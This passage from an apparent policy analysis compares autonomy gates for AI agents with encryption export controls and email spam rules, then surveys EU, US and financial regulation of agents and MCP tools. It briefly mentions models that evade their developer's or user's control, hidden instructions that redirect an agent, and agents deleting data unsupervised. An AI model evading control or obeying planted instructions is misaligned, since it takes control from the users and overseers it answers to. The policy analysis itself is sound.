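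Anyone who wanted something stronger could use PGP, a program for encrypting email and files that Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. Hoffman (2020), in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, recalls how he and the lawyers of PGP, Inc. found a lawful way to export it in 1997. They published the complete source code as a book, in a typeface suited to scanning, because exporting books was not banned. Activists bought the 12 volumes, some 6,000 pages, and took them to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. By August the code was on a website at the University of Oslo. The newsletter Cipher noted that a Dutch site had already posted the source code, with no claim that its export was legal. The book gave people abroad a copy that had been exported legally.

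Export controls did not keep strong encryption from every determined foreigner, but the government's aims were more modest. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a review by a committee of experts, describes two purposes, which were to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing. Intelligence officials accepted that encryption would weaken their intelligence gathering in the long run.

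By that standard, the committee thought the controls had a "nontrivial impact". A survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but very few foreign companies built encryption into the general software that most people used. Some foreign products were also badly made, including one that accepted a single-character key. The controls did not hurt major powers, which wrote their own encryption.

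Much of the effect of the export controls on encryption came through defaults. Netscape offered a web browser with strong encryption in shops and a version with weak encryption for download, because foreigners could download it too. Americans were free to use the strong version, but far more of them had the weak one because it was easier to get. The controls therefore made ordinary Americans less secure. The two-route model leaves out this effect because it covers only harmful attempts.

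The committee gave the controls only partial credit for the low use of encryption abroad. Few people in the United States used it either, so a lack of interest was probably part of the cause. In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of any encryption product to individuals, companies and other non-government users in all destinations. The gate had lasted about nine years after PGP's release. American vendors had complained for years about lost foreign sales, so the book can't have been the only reason for the change.

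Encryption is a good comparison for open-weight models and local MCP servers, which also keep working once somebody has a copy, although the largest open-weight models, unlike PGP, do not run on an ordinary computer. It is a poor comparison for a mailbox or a bank account. If the mail company has revoked someone's token, the source code for an MCP server will not get them into the mailbox. The export office also had only one chance to refuse, before the product left the country, whereas a model provider handles every request and can change its decision at any time.

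### Email

Email is closer to MCP in that it is an open protocol. Anyone can run a mail server and send messages to anyone else without asking permission, and a spammer whom one server turns away can set up another. Recipients' mail companies have still become the gatekeepers, because a spammer can't choose which company handles the recipient's mail. Email therefore weakens the argument that an open protocol makes autonomy gates unenforceable.

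When Gmail receives a message that appears to come from `office.example`, Google can check it in several ways. The owner of `office.example` publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail (a record called SPF) and a public key for checking signatures on its messages (DKIM). In a third record, DMARC, the owner specifies what receivers should do if neither check passes for the domain in the visible sender address. Many receivers also consult shared blocklists of addresses known for sending spam.

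Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate their email, avoid sending unwanted messages and make it easy to unsubscribe, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Google slows down mail from bulk senders who lack a DMARC record, and in November 2025 it began enforcing the rules more strictly, permanently rejecting some messages. It also tells senders to keep their spam rate below 0.30%, or about 15 complaints a day for someone who sends 5,000 messages.

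This did not require closing the protocol. A sender who dislikes Google's rules can use any server in the world, but the message still has to meet those rules to reach a Gmail inbox. In the model, Google's check is the gate that both routes pass through.

Much of the burden of email's spam controls has fallen on small senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require even those who send only a few messages a day to use SPF or DKIM and an encrypted connection, though these are fairly easy to set up. Each large receiver also uses its own methods to decide what is spam, which is the greater difficulty. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* notes that if a large mail company decides a small one's email is unwanted, the small one can barely function and has little recourse. Running a server has become so onerous that many people hand the job to a specialist,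 which concentrates the market further. Hackaday (2022) reported one operator's complaint that the outlook for people who run their own servers was bleak. Independent developers of agents could end up in a similar position if a few services decide which agents to admit, as Google has begun to do with Workspace.

The comparison with email fails because the two kinds of gate protect different people. Gmail's users don't want spam, so Google pleases them by blocking it. But a user who leaves an agent running all night wants it to keep running, so a service that refuses to allow this will annoy its own customer.

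Sender authentication also identifies a domain, not a person. A spammer can buy a domain and publish all the right records, so receivers still have to judge by reputation and complaints. An agent that sends through its user's Gmail account passes all these checks because the email does come from that account. Recipients' complaints may eventually stop an agent that sends a thousand emails, but nothing in the system will distinguish a single email to the right person from one the user wrote.

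## What regulators can require, and of whom

Drivers can exceed a speed limit, but the limit still has some effect because number plates let police identify them. A law on AI agents could work similarly, by punishing people who avoid a gate instead of making the gate impossible to avoid. This would work only if an authority can identify the party the law binds, has power over it, and requires something the party can do.

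### Seven parties that a law could bind

| Party | Can an authority find it? | Is it within reach? | What could it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes | Usually, because it sells in the country | Test the model, report incidents, refuse customers |
| Host application's developer | If it is a company | If it has customers or offices there | Set defaults, build in approvals and logs |
| Deploying company | Yes | Yes | Limit tools, assign supervisors, keep logs |
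| MCP server's author | If it is a company; otherwise there may be only a username | Often not | Remove or narrow a tool |
| Registry | Yes | Usually | Verify publishers, remove malicious servers |
| Service owner | Yes | Usually, and always if it needs a license | Refuse actions, ask the user to confirm |
| Individual user | Through their accounts | Yes, in their own country | Supervise the agent |

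Companies that deploy agents are the easiest to regulate. They have an address, a bank account and often a regulator, and their employees can report them. They also control their staff's work accounts, so they can obey an order to put a tool behind an approval step. Their main difficulty is knowing which agents they have. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, tells companies to record agents that teams installed without going through central purchasing.

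Model providers are also few and well known, but an authority has less power over open-weight models. Once a developer has published the weights, the authority would have to turn to the companies that host the model for others.

A rule for server authors would reach companies such as PayPal and GitHub, whose official servers make up over half of the downloads in Stein's count. It would miss most other authors, who may be students, hobbyists or criminals in any country. Even a willing author could not follow a rule about supervision, because a tool call does not record whether anyone is supervising the AI.

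Registries are a more promising target because a handful of sites distribute most servers, and Microsoft owns two of them, GitHub and npm. An authority could order these sites to check who publishes each server and to take down any that steal data. But the order would not affect a server that the user's own coding agent writes.

Individuals are easy to find after something goes wrong, because the bank, the mail company and the model provider all have records. Without monitoring people's computers, it would be almost impossible to check beforehand whether they supervise their agents.

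Regulators often find it easier to claim jurisdiction than to enforce it. The EU's AI Act binds companies anywhere in the world if they sell an AI system in the EU or if its use affects people there, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Microsoft would pay a European fine to keep its European customers, but a volunteer abroad who gives away an MCP server has no such customers and could ignore the fine.

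### What the EU asks of model providers

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. It separates general-purpose models from the AI systems that companies build with them and has no category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover agents, but calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary". Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition of an AI system may not cover agents' autonomous actions, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*.

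His worry about the definition seems exaggerated. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) check each element of the definition and find that an agent satisfies them all. The definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", and an assistant that sends email meets both conditions. It is less clear that the duties attached to the definition suit agents.

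Under the EU's AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must document them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them against attacks, secure them and report serious incidents. A model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations or if the European Commission designates it. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that designation.

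Providers can meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere have signed the Code, according to AAIF. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. It still had to comply with the Act but could show compliance another way.

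The chapter, published as the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), deals with tools and autonomy in several places:

- It lists "access to tools" and the "level of human oversight" among the possible sources of systemic risk.
- It treats versions of a model with access to different tools as different versions, which a provider may have to assess separately.
- It requires evaluators to give the model tools equivalent to those it will have in use, including tools that similar models already have, if the provider knows about them.
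- It requires evaluators to get at least as much out of the model as the relevant misusers could.
- It requires the provider to keep a description of how its model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

Before MCP, a provider could plausibly have tested a model with the few tools it sold with that model. Customers can now connect almost any tool, so "equivalent" tools should include at least a browser and a command line, which can stand in for many narrower ones.

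The Code therefore requires model providers to consider affordances but gives no one a veto over a particular tool. Providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must hold back a model that does not meet them. A provider that finds its model too dangerous with a command line could refuse to release it, restrict access or train it to refuse certain tasks, but it could not stop customers with access from connecting a command line. The underlying difficulty, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out, is that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only within a particular configuration of tools.

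Under the Code, a regulator is most likely to learn about agents in use from incident reports. A provider that learns of its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach has five days to send an initial report. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health or property. For an attack like GTG-1002's, the first report would be due while the provider was still finding and banning accounts. The report must include the chain of events that led to the harm, so the tools should appear in it.

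The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would work well for a model that customers reach through an API, but badly for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

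### Who becomes the provider when a company adds tools

The Act puts most duties on a system's "provider", roughly whoever develops it and offers it under their own name, even free of charge. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority and has lighter duties. Consider a company that wants an email assistant:

| What the company does | Its role under the AI Act | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
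| Subscribes to a finished assistant | Deployer | Few duties |
| Builds an assistant on another company's model, connects it to a mail server and offers it under its own name | Provider of an AI system | It must make sure people know they are dealing with AI |
| Connects the assistant to job applications and has it rank the candidates | Provider of a high-risk system | The full high-risk duties, from December 2027 |
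| Retrains the model using over a third of the computing power that went into its original training | Probably the provider of a model as well | Documentation duties for the model |

The one-third threshold comes from Commission guidelines that do not bind courts, as Nannini and colleagues point out. Connecting a tool requires no training, so a company could add a thousand MCP servers without becoming a model provider.

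A company may become a system provider without noticing. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) warns that a company becomes one by building existing AI software into its own product and offering that product. It adds that a company that runs a language model on its own servers for its employees is generally a provider too, though its duties remain manageable if it avoids high-risk uses.

A new tool matters legally when it gives the system a new purpose. Connecting a calendar to an email assistant has no legal effect. AAIF gives the example of a program that summarizes documents, which may carry few duties until a company connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. That company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if another company built the program.

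Under an amendment adopted in June 2026, the original company must still give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that these duties do not apply if the company "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Every vendor of a general-purpose assistant has a reason to specify this.

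The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A company that advertises an agent for "any task" while prohibiting recruitment in its terms could therefore have the duties of a high-risk provider. This would push vendors either to narrow their products or to build in controls.

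### What the high-risk duties will cover

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that simplifies the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or the management of critical infrastructure. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

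From those dates, providers will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, log events automatically and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to intervene or stop the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Deployers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system and generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement for high-risk systems is close to an autonomy gate, but it does not require a person to approve each action. The Act does require approval for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under the general requirement, a recruitment agent could reject hundreds of applicants in a night if someone competent could have stopped it, although other rules, such as data protection law's limits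 on automated decisions, might still restrict this.

Sources disagree about how many agents these duties will reach. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, suggests that a system able to change databases or send emails might count as high-risk because its failures can do serious harm. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) says agents that take consequential actions, such as financial transactions, are likely to be classified as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues argue that the classification depends on the domain, not the technology, and the text of the Act supports them. It lists deciding who gets a loan as a high-risk use, but not deleting all of someone's email, even if the agent does so unsupervised.

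The most specific guidance on tools therefore applies to systems that most people don't use. Technical standards are meant to explain how providers can meet the high-risk duties. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft on cybersecurity uses the example of an email agent, which should be allowed to read messages but not to send or delete them. They also argue that developers have to enforce such limits outside the model, because a hidden instruction can change what a model does but not what its access token permits. An ordinary email assistant is not high-risk, so its developer doesn't have to follow the example.

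Nannini and colleagues are much stricter about the systems that the duties do cover. They argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace, and that providers should begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's actions, data flows and connected systems. An MCP server can change its list of tools at any time, so such an inventory could quickly become wrong. A company could deal with this by approving exact versions of servers and blocking the rest at a gateway. The need for an accurate inventory would then give it a legal reason to build a gate that many companies now treat as optional.

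The EU AI Act places few obligations on developers of MCP servers. A server that only translates requests into a mail company's format infers nothing, so it is probably not an AI system. Article 25 requires companies that supply tools for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give its provider the information and help it needs to comply, but it exempts anyone who publishes tools under a free and open-source license. The provider remains responsible for the whole system, so it must either examine the free server itself or choose one from a company that will sign such an agreement.

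### State laws and voluntary standards in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

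The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The harm has to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm that a model does in combination with other software counts only if the model contributed to it materially, which could matter when a tool made the harm possible.

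SB 53 requires developers to plan for unsupervised agents that cause disasters. It does not regulate which tools a customer connects, and a $10,000 theft by an agent is far below its threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 is aimed at the same small group of companies. These laws bind frontier model developers, who are the easiest to find, and leave host developers, server authors and deploying companies to general law unless they also train a frontier model.

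Federal work on AI agents has mostly been about standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards that companies don't usually have to follow. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents. The next month, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

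At about the same time, NIST's cybersecurity center published a concept paper on how organizations could identify agents and control what they may access. It covered existing standards such as OAuth alongside MCP and focused on agents that companies use internally. Gateways and login systems already work fairly well for these agents. The paper should make good gates easier to build, but it does not address people who avoid them.

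Voluntary standards can become binding in other ways. A government department can require them of its suppliers, an insurer can ask about them, and a court can treat them as evidence of what a careful company would have done. These mechanisms affect companies with contracts or assets, but someone running OpenClaw at home would be affected only if a product they use adopts the standard.

Singapore's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises companies to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment and to decide which actions need a person's approval. It also warns that people who approve many actions may stop paying attention. China's binding 2023 rules for generative AI require security assessments and filings for some services open to the public, but exempt companies that use the technology only internally. These rules strongly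 limit which assistants a Chinese user can easily get, but they were not designed to control individual tool calls.

### Financial rules that apply whoever is calling

Financial regulators already require something like an autonomy gate, mostly under rules older than AI agents. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 market access rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or let their customers do so. The broker must check every order before it goes out and block any that exceeds a preset credit limit or appears to be a mistake. The checks must stay under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer's trading program can't switch them off. The rule applies whether a person, a simple algorithm or a language model wrote the order.

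On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The following year, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. The rule had not prevented the accident, but the Commission could easily identify the responsible party. It did not have to establish who had been supervising the software, because the rule required Knight to have an adequate gate and Knight's was inadequate.

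European firms that trade by algorithm must notify their regulator that they do so, and must have a "kill" function that cancels all outstanding orders at once. Firms that give customers direct access to a trading venue must set limits on those customers' orders. Europe's two-factor rule for online payments applies to the bank regardless of which program started the payment.

These rules show that a legislature can require a service to keep a gate without defining "AI agent." They work partly because only licensed firms can connect to an exchange or hold bank deposits. A regulator can threaten to take away a firm's license, and a customer who dislikes the checks can't avoid them by starting an exchange. Most online services need no license, so regulators have less leverage over them.

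Financial law can also leave the user with the loss. US rules generally protect customers against unauthorized electronic transfers. That protection does not cover transfers by someone the customer gave the means of access to, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. This exception was written for people such as relatives and employees. It is unclear how it would apply when a customer gives an agent their banking password and the agent pays the wrong company. If banks can refuse to refund such losses, they will have less reason to build a confirmation step for agents.

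### Proposals for regulating tools

Stein proposes that governments oversee the tools that agents use as well as what models write. Some regulators already track how far critical companies depend on a few language models, and Stein suggests that they also monitor which tools are available to agents and whether these companies use them. The British trial with financial authorities tested the monitoring of publicly available tools. To find out what a bank's agents can actually do, a financial supervisor would have to ask the bank, which its existing powers usually allow. The proposal is therefore one of the easiest to carry out, but it would give regulators information without blocking any agent's actions.

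Others would regulate the software that runs the agent. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight has to shift toward the "orchestration layer", where agents plan tasks and work with one another across systems. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, similarly distinguish access control, which governs what data a system may use, from action control, which also governs its tools and actions as it acts. Both ideas fit a company that runs its agents on one platform, but a home user controls the orchestration software and can replace it.

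*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* proposes that every hosted agent should have a log that nobody can alter and a way to refer decisions to a person, with stricter requirements for regulated industries. Logs would help most after an incident, when the model provider, the server author and the deploying company may each blame the others. The proposal is based on an analysis of a single commercial agent platform and covers only hosted agents. A platform operator can keep a log out of its customers' reach, but an agent on a user's laptop writes its log where the user can delete it.

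In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Werbach proposes registering agents roughly as states register companies. The register would record an agent's function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may access and how autonomous it is. Registration would also bring legal protections, to give deployers a reason to take part. This incentive is sensible because honest declarations under Google's Workspace rules currently bring extra restrictions. But the protections would have to outweigh the burden of registering, and they would attract only deployers who worry about lawsuits.

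The EU's own register is weaker. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the register records a system's existence and provider but does not bind the system's conduct to that record. The register also leaves out agents that are not high-risk, which are probably the majority. Identifiers attached to each running agent would be more useful to a website than a public list, but only if the law also penalized operators who omit them.

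A rule that a person must authenticate before certain actions applies to every caller, so services don't need to recognize which callers are agents. Legislators could model such a rule on the European payment rule, listing actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting an entire mailbox or transferring a domain name, and requiring the service to get a fresh confirmation through a channel that the calling program doesn't control. AAIF already advises companies to require human approval before an agent takes an action that could affect someone's rights, money, job or access to a service.

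Users could not avoid such a rule by switching host applications or models. The rule would also annoy people who don't use agents, and if the list were long, they would approve requests as automatically as Anthropic's testers did, so the list would have to be short enough that requests are unusual. Each confirmation would also have to be tied to a particular action, because a person could lend an agent a credential that only proves its holder is human.

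Duties on registries would reach the many servers whose authors no authority can find. A legislature could require registries to verify publishers, pass on security warnings and tell users when a server they installed has been removed. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to let people report illegal content and to act on valid reports. That probably covers a server written to steal passwords, but it does not cover one that sends email as described, which is legal. Registry duties would therefore help against malicious tools but have almost no effect on how much autonomy a user gives an agent.

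### Whether existing law is enough

Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* describes agents as subject to overlapping laws that were not written specifically for them. Supporters of relying on existing law can argue that the harmful act is nearly always illegal already. Someone who has an agent send fraudulent emails commits fraud, and a company whose agent rejects applicants because of their ethnicity is breaking discrimination law. In Nannini and colleagues' detailed mapping, payment law applies to a payment, the Digital Services Act to a published post, and data protection law to a message about a customer, whatever the agent's architecture.

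Rules about actions also stay useful longer than rules about protocols. A law that required approval for every MCP tool call would not cover an agent that uses a command line, and would become obsolete if developers moved to another standard. The market access rule has needed no amendment for language models because it applies to orders.

This argument is strongest where an agent must go through a regulated service to cause harm. An email provider has no general legal duty to ask whether a person approved an email, and when an agent deletes files on its user's laptop, no outside service is involved. The law also usually responds after the harm, so it depends on finding someone who can pay. *Systematization of Knowledge* leaves open whether the model's developer, the MCP server's provider or the organization using the agent should be liable when the agent deletes customer data.

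The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. People can claim compensation for a defective program without proving that its maker was careless, and the loss of private data counts as damage. If a commercial agent destroyed a student's thesis, the student might therefore have a claim, provided a court found the agent defective and not merely badly instructed. Free software that volunteers supply outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in that product.

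Open-source servers benefit from several such exemptions. Besides the one in Article 25, the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main security duties start in December 2027, excludes software shared without a commercial purpose. There are good reasons for this, since a volunteer who had to complete a conformity assessment would stop publishing. Users would then lose a harmless calendar connector, while a criminal could still keep the same code on a private disk. Because of the exemptions, a company that uses a free server becomes responsible for it. If an individual uses the server at home, nobody is responsible for it under the AI Act, which exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

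Supporters of stricter law could ask legislators to remove the personal exemption. An authority would then have a rule that millions of people might break unnoticed, and could enforce it only in the few cases it learned of for other reasons. In most of those cases the person would already have broken another law, so removing the exemption would add little unless the rule covered something both dangerous and currently legal, such as letting an agent with advanced hacking skills run unattended on an open network.

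Liability does not help much with the worst misuse, since a person willing to cause mass deaths is unlikely to fear a lawsuit, and no damages would repair the harm. The law has to act beforehand, by regulating the few companies able to build models that could help such a person. The frontier laws in California and New York follow this reasoning, imposing heavy requirements on a few developers and none on the people who write email tools. The protection these laws provide weakens once a comparable open-weight model is available.
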